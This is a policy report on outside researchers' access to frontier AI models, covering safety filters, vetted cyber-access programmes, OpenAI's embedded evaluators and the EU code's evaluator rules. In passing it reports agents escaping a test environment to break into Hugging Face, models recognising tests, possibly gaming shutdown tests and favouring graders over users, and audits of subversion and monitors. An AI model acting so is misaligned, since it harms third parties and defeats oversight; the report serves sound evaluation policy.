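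One person who studies the inner workings of small, old models such as GPT-2 had less trouble, using about two million tokens without being blocked. Another gave up after a few refusals, partly for fear that Fable was secretly making its other answers worse, a fear that continued after the policy that caused it ended. These reports are too few to show how much safety work the filters stopped, but they do show that the problem also affected people who don't work on hacking or weapons.

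There still seems to have been no exemption for safety research by October 6, when Anthropic set out its new tiers of access for security professionals. Anthropic had also announced a programme for life scientists. There have been individual arrangements, however. METR has said that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards to evaluate before release. This let METR study the model, but not necessarily use it as a tool for other research.

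### Vetted access for cybersecurity

Security researchers have had a clearer route to access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber vets individuals and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work. It was running by June. By then, Anthropic had promised a similar programme for Mythos 5 but had not set a date.

Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, already let organisations use its Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it would expand the programme. SecurityWeek reported that access to Mythos-class models would follow. By October the programme had three tiers, all of which included Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic had moved the Glasswing partners into one of them, called Specialized Access. Security teams could now apply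 for access that Anthropic had first given to a list of partners.

The programmes are otherwise similar, according to Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's and then applied to Anthropic's (*Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*). Both companies ask who the applicant is and whether the work is legitimate, so a small security firm can qualify without protecting 100 million people. The companies still decide who gets access, and RUSI reports that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have received.

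A control researcher whose experiments involve hacking tasks might qualify for one of these programmes, but the programme would help only with the cyber filters. Nobody in the discussion among safety researchers knew of a programme that lifted the limits on AI development, which are most likely to affect people who train and test models.

### The argument for a small model access gap

In late June one of the participants argued that outside safety groups should make reducing the model access gap one of their top priorities for the next six to twelve months. The participant claimed that outsiders are better suited to some important work, such as auditing the companies. The safety groups may soon have billions of dollars to spend, and the most promising thing to buy would be the labour of AI systems. If the best systems stay inside the companies, the same money will achieve much less.

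The author tried to quantify this using the AI Futures model, a forecast. "Uplift" means how many times more productive AI makes people who do software research. The table compares the uplift of company employees, who have the newest model, with that of outsiders, who get each model three or six months later. The last column divides the employees' uplift by the outsiders'.

| Date in the projection | Company employees | Outsiders, three months behind | Outsiders, six months behind | Resulting gap |
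|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 to 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 to 189 |

The delay is the same in every row, but the gap grows because the forecast predicts that models will improve faster and faster. In May 2029, an outsider three months behind would be using February's model, with an uplift of 84, while employees would have an uplift of 1,700. The author would call access roughly equal only if the gap were below 1.2.

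These are one author's projections, and the outsiders' figures for June 2028 are guesses. The author expects the table to overstate the gap, because much outside work is harder to speed up than software research. Elsewhere the author gives a range of 2 to 60. The largest figures assume a superintelligent system by May 2029. Anyone who doubts that forecast can ignore the last row, but the general point depends only on steady improvement and a delay.

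Delays of this length have already happened. Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview on April 7, 63 days before the public could use Fable 5 and 85 days before Fable returned from its suspension. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview even earlier. The author also thought it plausible that companies would not widely release another generation of models. So far they have, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in September, though Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to approved users.

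The author considered filters a minor cause of the gap and ranked models that companies never release as the main one. The accounts from Redwood and METR suggest that filters mattered more than the author thought, at least for researchers who study AI itself.

### The security case

Anthropic had good reasons to keep Mythos Preview from most people in April. A flaw in a widely used operating system can expose millions of machines, and patches take time to write and install. Software makers who see the flaws first can fix some of them before attackers have a similar tool. On June 2 the company said it still had not developed safeguards strong enough for a public release. When it released Fable a week later, it accepted that the safeguards would raise many false alarms.

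Every organisation on the list also adds risk. According to Techzine, security firm founder Justin Beals warned that organisations with access to powerful cyber models could become targets themselves. Small research groups with few security staff might be attractive targets.

The advantage to defenders is temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate that downloadable models are only six to nine months behind the best. It argues that long-term restriction would concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and leave everyone else with weak defences, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

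These are reasons to keep the list short, but they do not determine who should be on it. Adding 20 safety groups to the 200 organisations in Glasswing would have lengthened the list by a tenth. If the groups met the same security requirements, the extra risk would probably have been modest. Anthropic could have weighed that risk against the value of their research, which was not part of its published criterion.

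### Friends and critics

Companies may also be slow to admit safety groups because they don't want to look as if they are favouring friends. Many people at these groups know people at the companies, and special access has usually come through an individual employee or a small team. A company that admits one group may also have to explain why it refused the next. The easiest way to avoid both problems is to refuse everyone, including groups whose work deserves support.

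A company is more likely to refuse a group whose work it would struggle to defend in public. The operator of a water system has an obvious reason to check its software for flaws. A company would find it harder to explain to a journalist or an investor why a group of philosophers needs a dangerous model, even if their research is useful. Fear of favouritism can therefore lead a company to choose applicants whose merit is obvious, even when others would do more good.

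Critics who do get access through friendships face a different problem. If a group's research depends on a company's goodwill, it has a reason to avoid annoying the people who can withdraw access. Even without a threat, its staff may choose a less awkward research question or complain in private rather than in public. A group's most persuasive case for access is that its work is useful to the company, which a group collecting evidence of the company's recklessness can hardly argue.

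METR shows how this might look in practice, although nothing suggests that it has softened its findings. The employee quoted above said that METR is not very adversarial towards the companies day to day and does not use all of its options. But the employee expected METR to eventually complain in public, usually in its report on the model, if a company denied it the access it needed. Control over what it publishes protects METR more than good relations with the companies do, and a group without that control would be in a much weaker position.

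### Three proposed remedies

The first proposal is for each company to publish its policy on outside access. The company could change the policy at any time but would have to announce the change. Employees who want to give an outsider special access now have to arrange it case by case, which can take so long that the model is no longer new. With a written policy, they could follow the usual rule for each release, and outsiders could ask for changes to particular lines. RUSI similarly asks for published criteria, clarity about who sets them, and some recourse for those who are refused.

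A published rule can still be a poor one. Anthropic published its Glasswing criterion, which left out safety researchers. A company that has to defend its policy in public may also choose a narrower one than its staff would apply in private, because no one can check who counts as "people trying to make AI go well". And a policy would not have helped foreign users on June 12, when the company had to obey the government. Still, the proposal would take little effort and would let outsiders see when access gets worse. Governments can write such rules too, as in the European code of practice's rules for evaluators.

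A second idea is a broker, an organisation that negotiates with companies on behalf of many small groups. It would know each company's rules and whom to contact. It could arrange a security review for a group that had never needed one, and an independent researcher with no contacts at Anthropic could go to it for help. Larger groups might prefer to use their own contacts, and the broker would need talented people who could otherwise be doing research.

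A broker would help most when a company is willing in principle but slow. It could not have made a safety group's software matter to 100 million people. If a company offered ten places and the broker had forty clients, the broker would also have to choose whom to put forward, and its clients might trust it less afterwards.

In the most ambitious proposal, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that companies create a class of "pseudo-employees" who have no shares in the company and stay fairly separate from its business. They could have a company laptop, access to internal models and discussions, and a pass to the building. Banking has a precedent for this, as some regulators work full-time in the head offices of the banks they oversee. A company that already trusts thousands of employees with a model could apply the same security checks to these outsiders.

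Places would still be limited. One estimate is that pseudo-employees could make up perhaps 5% of a company's workforce, which it gives as about a hundred people at Anthropic, assuming a workforce of about 5,000. That is a miscalculation, because 5% of 5,000 is 250 and a hundred is 2%. In teams of six, the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI, a hundred places would be enough for 16 organisations and 250 for 41. Both figures depend on a guess about how many pseudo-employees a company would accept.

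Pseudo-employees would probably have to sign strict confidentiality agreements, and each could work with only one company at a time. This would suit researchers who need one company's newest model for a long project, but not evaluators who compare several companies. The status would also not have protected foreign researchers from the government's order in June, which covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. OpenAI's embedded assessors have some of the same access, but OpenAI brought them in to examine its safety work, not to pursue their own research.

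## OpenAI's four embedded evaluators: selection by contract

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that would examine its models from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two months earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The four got less access than that, and their terms differed. OpenAI also kept the power to select what the evaluators could use or publish. Under Apollo's contract, for example, OpenAI decides which employees the evaluators may question and can keep some of their evidence out of the published reports.

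### From a pledge to four contracts

Until recently, AI companies usually brought in outside evaluators when a model was finished and about to be released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can do harm while only the company's employees are using it, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and evaluators cannot check these procedures by querying the finished model. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

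An incident in July made the argument more urgent. During a cybersecurity exercise, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate. They had two days on site and then two more visits, six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they admitted was much worse than a human researcher's. (The parent organisation of Mother Jones has sued OpenAI.)

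METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The exercise ran from July 21 to August 11. Both researchers had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace the development of frontier AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Altman said on September 12 that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But OpenAI linked the four agreements, when it announced them, to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.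 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, noticed that the announcement left out Altman's pledge and took this as a sign that OpenAI was backing away from it.

Anthropic made its pledge first, but OpenAI seemed to be first to act, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. OpenAI's four evaluators are all research organisations that specialise in AI models, whereas Anthropic is starting with the consulting firm Accenture.

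### How OpenAI picked them

OpenAI had published principles for outside assessments by September 30, when Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) linked to them. On October 9, OpenAI said in a statement that it was finalising contracts with assessors and would give details within weeks (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI's staff then apparently chose the evaluators at their own discretion. The best clues to how they chose are the company's past dealings with the evaluators and the proposals two of them had made.

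OpenAI already knew METR and Apollo well. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), both had tested its models before release and published reports, METR on GPT-5 and Apollo on o1. METR had also just spent part of the summer in OpenAI's offices.

The same two organisations largely wrote their own assignments. On October 1, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues to build frontier models. "Subversion" here means a model's attempt to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors.

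1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. No model attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. Someone would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Six weeks later OpenAI asked Apollo to assess nearly the same four claims about its own models. METR also published proposals in October, but OpenAI accepted only part of them. The company acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by Mother Jones, that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had outlined. Both evaluators had in effect submitted a research proposal to the company they wanted to study, and the company was free to approve only the parts it liked.

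The subject of this first phase may explain why some earlier testers are absent. OpenAI wanted assessments of alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so it had less need for SecureBio and Irregular, which specialise in biology and cybersecurity respectively. Redwood's absence is harder to explain, since it took part in both of the summer exercises. Redwood may not have wanted a place, so its absence doesn't show that OpenAI turned it down.

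A company has good reason to start with evaluators it knows, because they have shown that they can keep secrets and already have tools that work on its models. But newcomers can only build such a record by getting access, which makes it hard for them to catch up. Public criticism in November was mostly about the terms of access. thezvi criticised those terms too, but called the organisations themselves "four good picks".

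### Four tasks

The table shows what each evaluator is to do. Its sources are OpenAI's announcement as quoted in thezvi, Mother Jones, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

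| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess the four claims about subversion | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring systems, approved employees |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed; test the monitors themselves (scope still under discussion in November) | Checkpoints, records of the model's work in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
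| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough; in 2027, study how the company uses the results to decide on a release | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs, trace the causes of unwanted behaviour and help improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which it will study with its own tools |

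In its first assessment, METR decides what to investigate and how, but only within a training run that OpenAI selected. Transluce is reviewing tests that OpenAI designed, so its main job is to find what those tests miss.

Unlike the others, Goodfire, an interpretability company, will produce findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. It will also publish some of what it learns. To thezvi, this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may make the models safer, but it doesn't give the public an independent opinion of them.

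OpenAI has given Apollo far more time than it gave the summer's visitors. Six people for four months comes to roughly 500 working days. The three Hugging Face investigators had at most 18 days on site between them, and the two researchers who examined the monitoring system had about 32.

### Apollo's contract

Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. Its staff can query intermediate checkpoints and read relevant code, datasets and reinforcement learning records, including the model's written reasoning and the rewards it received, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The access covers only the claims, models and periods that Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has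 promised not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable.

That promise is hard to enforce. Almost any internal record of a training run contains intellectual property, so OpenAI would nearly always have a permitted reason to withhold one. An evaluator who hasn't seen the record can't easily tell whether that was the real reason.

Apollo can suggest names for the list of employees OpenAI approves for confidential discussions. If an employee who is not on the list approaches them, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, NPR reports. Apollo's staff work on OpenAI's equipment, and formal conversations are on the record.

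Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards subversion and the other on the remaining three claims. Each will explain its methods, conclusions and limits, including any questions Apollo could not answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion. It cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

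A separate rule bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish that if it found a log showing the gap. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but presumably could not repeat what the engineer said.

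The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, since an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story. It also weakens one of the main advantages of working inside the company, which is hearing about problems that nobody wrote down.

### Less than an employee's access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She wanted them to have those conversations because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. The evaluators had less access than an ordinary employee would, since none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and any who talked to employees could talk only to approved ones.

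METR's own standard for such work was higher. In October it wrote that outside experts should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This is less than the pseudo-employee status that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt has proposed, but it would let evaluators follow a question from one system to the next without negotiating access each time.

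Some tests check whether a model resists being shut down. TecnoAndroid cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, who pointed out that a company could have trained its model to do well on such a test. Evaluators could not detect this from the model's answers, but they might from the training data and test logs.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

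On this view, an evaluator needs only the access required to answer its question, and reading every employee's messages would be excessive. The argument's weakness is that OpenAI helps set the questions. Employee-like access would let an evaluator discover a problem that neither side had thought to include in the contract. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a similar point by contrasting real employee-level access with "being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise".

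The pilot is still a real improvement on testing finished models, and thezvi welcomes it but insists that it does not keep Altman's promise. A company that has never let outsiders watch a training run may reasonably want to start with one or two narrow projects, but then it should not have promised more.

### The dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety employees, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

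OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. After the three published an open letter, OpenAI added that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it did not want to argue over the details in public.

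The former employees gave a different account, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak said a manager told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong and gave him nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

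Both sides agree that the dismissals were related to contact with outsiders. They disagree about whether the three broke the rules and, if so, whether that was why they lost their jobs. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same confidential information. The former employees want to defend their reputations and may not know everything in the company's file. Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the employees, but those outsiders had not seen the evidence either.

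Whoever is right, the dismissals could make the evaluators' work harder. An employee on Apollo's approved list still has to judge how much to tell Apollo, and knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders. The safest course for that employee is to answer only what is asked. The three said in their letter that their dismissal was already making former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers.

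Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to break with METR, but METR was among the four organisations OpenAI chose the following month.

### Who has a stake in the findings

OpenAI offers everyone who assesses its models payment in money, API credits or other help with usage costs. Some organisations decline on principle. OpenAI says no payment depends on the results. An evaluator that refuses money avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on the company for its research material. OpenAI is supplying Apollo with computing power and tools as well as models, and none of the four evaluators could do this work if the company denied them access.

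OpenAI also has a large say in whether there will be another round. It describes the November agreements as a first phase, and Apollo called its pilot a first step towards broader rights. An evaluator that hopes to take part in the next round therefore has a reason not to displease OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases also approve the individual members of the evaluators' teams, so it could accept an organisation but exclude the staff member most critical of OpenAI. Vetting people who will handle secrets is reasonable, but evaluators would be better protected if OpenAI could refuse someone only on stated security grounds.

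A less obvious tie between Apollo and OpenAI is their joint research. They tested training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and studied how models behave when they know someone is watching. Apollo must now judge whether OpenAI's training rewards subversion, and may end up assessing methods it helped study. Not all of the earlier findings were favourable to OpenAI, however. One joint study found that, as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour what a grader wanted over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents these studies as the foundation of the new project, and they probably gave Apollo a better idea of where to look.

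Goodfire's position is the most awkward. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi relays. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways, so it is probably not desperate to please OpenAI. Still, if OpenAI could make another offer, Goodfire's owners have a financial reason to stay on good terms with it. This would be a serious problem if Goodfire's job were to give a public verdict, but it matters less for an adviser whose main readers are OpenAI's researchers.

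People can also move between evaluators and AI companies. CNA reports that the companies fear evaluators' staff could take secrets to a rival. Someone at an evaluator who wants a job at OpenAI may also hesitate to embarrass it. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce both risks, but it would make evaluators' posts harder to fill, because people qualified for them can also get jobs at AI companies.

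None of these ties is evidence that anyone has softened a finding. Some come from the same experience that makes the evaluators useful, so a company that excluded every organisation with a past connection might be left with people who had never studied its models. Formal independence standards, such as those in Europe's code of practice, can rule out some ties and require evaluators to disclose others.

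### What evaluators may publish

OpenAI's earlier contracts gave it tight control over publication. According to excerpts it released in 2025, organisations that tested models before release had to submit their papers to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing. The contracts treated both the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential, so an evaluator who thought the terms were too restrictive might have needed permission to explain what they were.

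The terms of the summer's review of the monitoring system were still fairly restrictive. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive material from it, and the researchers could not independently disclose what had been removed.

Apollo has better terms. It may publicly explain the conditions under which it worked and describe how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of the agreement. Suppose it concludes that training rewarded a model for hiding mistakes, and the proof is a confidential record. OpenAI could have the record removed, but Apollo could still publish the conclusion and say that some of the evidence for it is missing. Outsiders could not check the record themselves, but they would know that they were taking the conclusion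 on trust.

If OpenAI withholds too much, Apollo can report that it was unable to verify the claim. This right discourages secrecy because such a report may look worse for OpenAI than a minor flaw would have. But the right is only useful if Apollo is willing to risk an argument with OpenAI.

### The December dispute

In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving the evaluators the access it had promised. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch, Meinke said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this limit would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems pursue their makers' goals.

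OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said that the evaluators had OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks were ongoing.

Chen has a reasonable case for starting with reinforcement learning. It is the stage where rewards could teach a model to deceive, and the joint research had already found worrying changes during it. If Apollo can study only one stage, it may be most likely to find something in this one.

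Finding a problem, however, takes much less evidence than ruling one out. A single clear case would disprove the claim that no model attempted subversion during internal use, but even a large sample with no cases could not prove it. Suppose that Apollo reads *n* randomly chosen records of internal use, and that a share *p* of all the records contains an attempt that Apollo would recognise. The chance that it finds nothing is

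(1 − p)^n

If one record in 1,000 contains an attempt and Apollo reads 3,000, the chance of finding none is about 5%. So after finding no attempts in 3,000 records, Apollo could say with about 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 contains one. If OpenAI's agents had completed a million tasks, they could still have made almost 1,000 attempts. The calculation also covers only the records from which Apollo drew its sample, not other models or stages of training that Apollo could not see.

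In a memo, Nightingale similarly called the access insufficient for what Apollo is supposed to check, and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Transluce had already said when its own work began that its assessment was not comparable to one made with employee-level access.

Neither Meinke nor Chen has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit lies. Apollo could settle that by publishing what it asked for and what it received, if its right to describe its limits allows this. The two sides were still negotiating when the dispute became public, and Apollo's final report had no publication date.

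## The European code of practice: published criteria for evaluators

AI companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models. They also promise to publish the criteria they use to choose evaluators for models already on sale, though not for unreleased ones. The company still chooses the evaluators, but it has to explain part of that choice to a regulator. Evaluators and American state legislatures have written their own rules about which ties to a company disqualify an evaluator.

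### Two promises

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models, which are risks of large-scale harm to public health, security or society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The rules on evaluators are in the safety and security chapter, which the Commission says is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

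Signatories make two separate promises about outside evaluators. Appendix 3.5 covers tests before a model goes on sale, and Measure 3.5 covers monitoring afterwards.

| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of evaluators | Not stated | An "adequate number" |
| Access | "Adequate" for the tests; may include activations, gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards | The most capable version on sale, its written reasoning, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards |
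| Cost | The company provides adequate computing and engineering support | Free to the evaluator |
| Who may be chosen | Evaluators who meet three conditions in the code | Evaluators who meet criteria that the company publishes |
| Exceptions | The model is as safe as an earlier one, or the company could not appoint a qualified evaluator | The model is as safe as an earlier one |

The industry's own position was weaker than the code's, which requires outside assessments unless one of the listed exceptions applies. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice at the forum's member AI companies, treats them as something to use "where appropriate".

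### Models already on sale

Measure 3.5 comes closest to an open application programme. Because companies must publish criteria "for assessing applications", they presumably have to consider applications rather than rely on invitations alone.

A company may admit a different number of groups, and set different criteria and security rules, for each kind of access. It might let 50 groups query the public model, show ten of them its reasoning and give three the helpful-only version, which has reduced safeguards. This makes sense because helpful-only models are the easiest to misuse.

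The credit programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could count towards this promise, since both companies publish eligibility rules, but only for access to public models. The usual award of $1,000 is also probably not always "adequate free access". At the prices assumed earlier, one attempt at a long agent task costs $11.25, so an evaluator who wanted ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would need $11,250 in credits, about 11 times the usual award.

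The code also gives evaluators some protection. A company may not take legal or technical action against them for their tests or for publishing the results if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing people's data. It can delay publication by at most 30 business days after it learns of a finding, except in rare cases, such as when publication would make the danger materially worse. It may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce risk, and it needs their permission to train models on the prompts or answers.

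This is much of what researchers wanted when they asked for a safe harbour in 2024. But the promise seems to cover only evaluators admitted under the measure, so it does little for applicants the company rejected. A company could probably also reject a critic's next application, because that is not clearly "legal or technical retaliation".

### Unreleased models

For tests before release, the code sets minimum qualifications and companies don't have to publish any criteria of their own. Evaluators need:

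- significant expertise in the risk, along with technical skill and experience in evaluating models
- appropriate information security
- an agreement to protect the company's confidential information, if they need to see any.

The code also gives examples of suitable expertise for people on evaluation teams: a relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field, or having designed a widely used test. In a new field, equivalent experience counts.

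The conditions don't require a university post or earlier work with the company, and both individuals and organisations can qualify. Someone with no contacts at OpenAI could therefore be eligible to test its next model, but small groups may struggle to meet the security requirement. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys which found that AI auditing is concentrated in well-resourced places and that people from the Global South are underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society. The security requirement, though reasonable and published, could still exclude many of them.

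The conditions do not mention nationality either, so they do not exclude foreign evaluators, but a company could meet its obligations with American evaluators alone. When Anthropic left Britain's AISI out of its testing in September, AISI could not have claimed a place under the code.

The code does not state how many evaluators a company needs, but every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. Few organisations are likely to be expert in all four. A company with a new frontier model might therefore need three or four evaluators, or twice as many if it wanted a second opinion on each risk.

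### Going without evaluators

Companies can skip outside testing, before and after release, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on the same risk. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. It must not score higher on relevant quick benchmarks, beyond a small margin, and the company must know of no other difference that could materially raise the risk. Smaller and cheaper models might qualify, but a new flagship model rarely would, since companies usually sell those on their higher scores.

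The exception depends heavily on the company's own judgement. The earlier model can be one that went on sale before the chapter came out in July 2025, provided the company knows it well and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Outsiders may never have tested it. The company also runs the benchmarks for the comparison, so its results help determine whether anyone else needs to test the new model.

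The other exception applies only before release, when a company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The company must have started the search early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that qualifies for this exception can still release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

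A company might try to make its search for an evaluator fail by offering terms that no qualified evaluator would accept, such as only two days with the model. But two days would hardly meet its promise of adequate time, and it would also have to justify the exception to the regulator.

The process is also slow. A public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, not counting the time the company needs to read applications, vet people and sign contracts. By comparison, the Spanish team finished its tests less than six weeks after OpenAI announced its open call in December 2024. Companies that release a model every few months will probably keep a list of approved evaluators instead of searching again each time, which favours those already on the list.

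### How much "adequate" leaves open

Much depends on the word "adequate", which the code's glossary does not define. The glossary does define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a company could not call a measure appropriate merely because it was convenient. Companies must also interpret the whole chapter in light of that purpose. An adequate number of evaluators is therefore presumably enough to find the risks, which may be more than the company would prefer to supervise, but reasonable people could still disagree about whether that means three or 30.

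A fixed number would also have caused problems. If the code had required at least ten evaluators for a risk that only five organisations in the world knew how to test, companies would have had to fill the remaining places with unqualified people.

The code helps less when more evaluators qualify than a company can admit. If 30 evaluators meet the conditions for testing an unreleased model and the company can supervise only five, the company may pick any five. For models on sale, it must use its published criteria, but these could be as loose as the unweighted criteria for Anthropic's AI for Science. Companies do not have to give rejected applicants a reason, hear appeals or publish the number of applications.

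Published criteria still give a rejected applicant a basis for challenging the decision. If a company's criteria call for experience in testing biological risks and it turns down a team with ten years of that experience, the team can point this out in public or to the regulator. The same team would have no grounds for complaint under Anthropic's rules for safety credits, which let Anthropic reject anyone for any reason.

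### What the regulator sees

The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, receives a report on each one. If outsiders tested the model before release, the company must explain why it chose them, by referring to the qualifications in the code. If no outsiders tested it, the company must show which exception applied. It also has to describe the access evaluators received, or arrange for them to tell the AI Office directly. In December, outsiders could not tell how much access OpenAI had refused Apollo. A report of this kind would at least give a regulator an account of the access.

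Companies may withhold parts of the report from the AI Office only if national security law requires it. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce risk. Outsiders can therefore read the criteria for evaluators of released models, but may never learn why a company chose the people who tested an unreleased one.

The report is due when the model goes on sale, after testing has ended. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The interim report does not have to explain the choice of evaluators. Any objection to that choice is likely to come too late to affect that model's testing, although the company would have to expect the same objection with its next model.

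The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. Its powers include demanding information, getting access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. It can now dispute a company's judgment about what is adequate.

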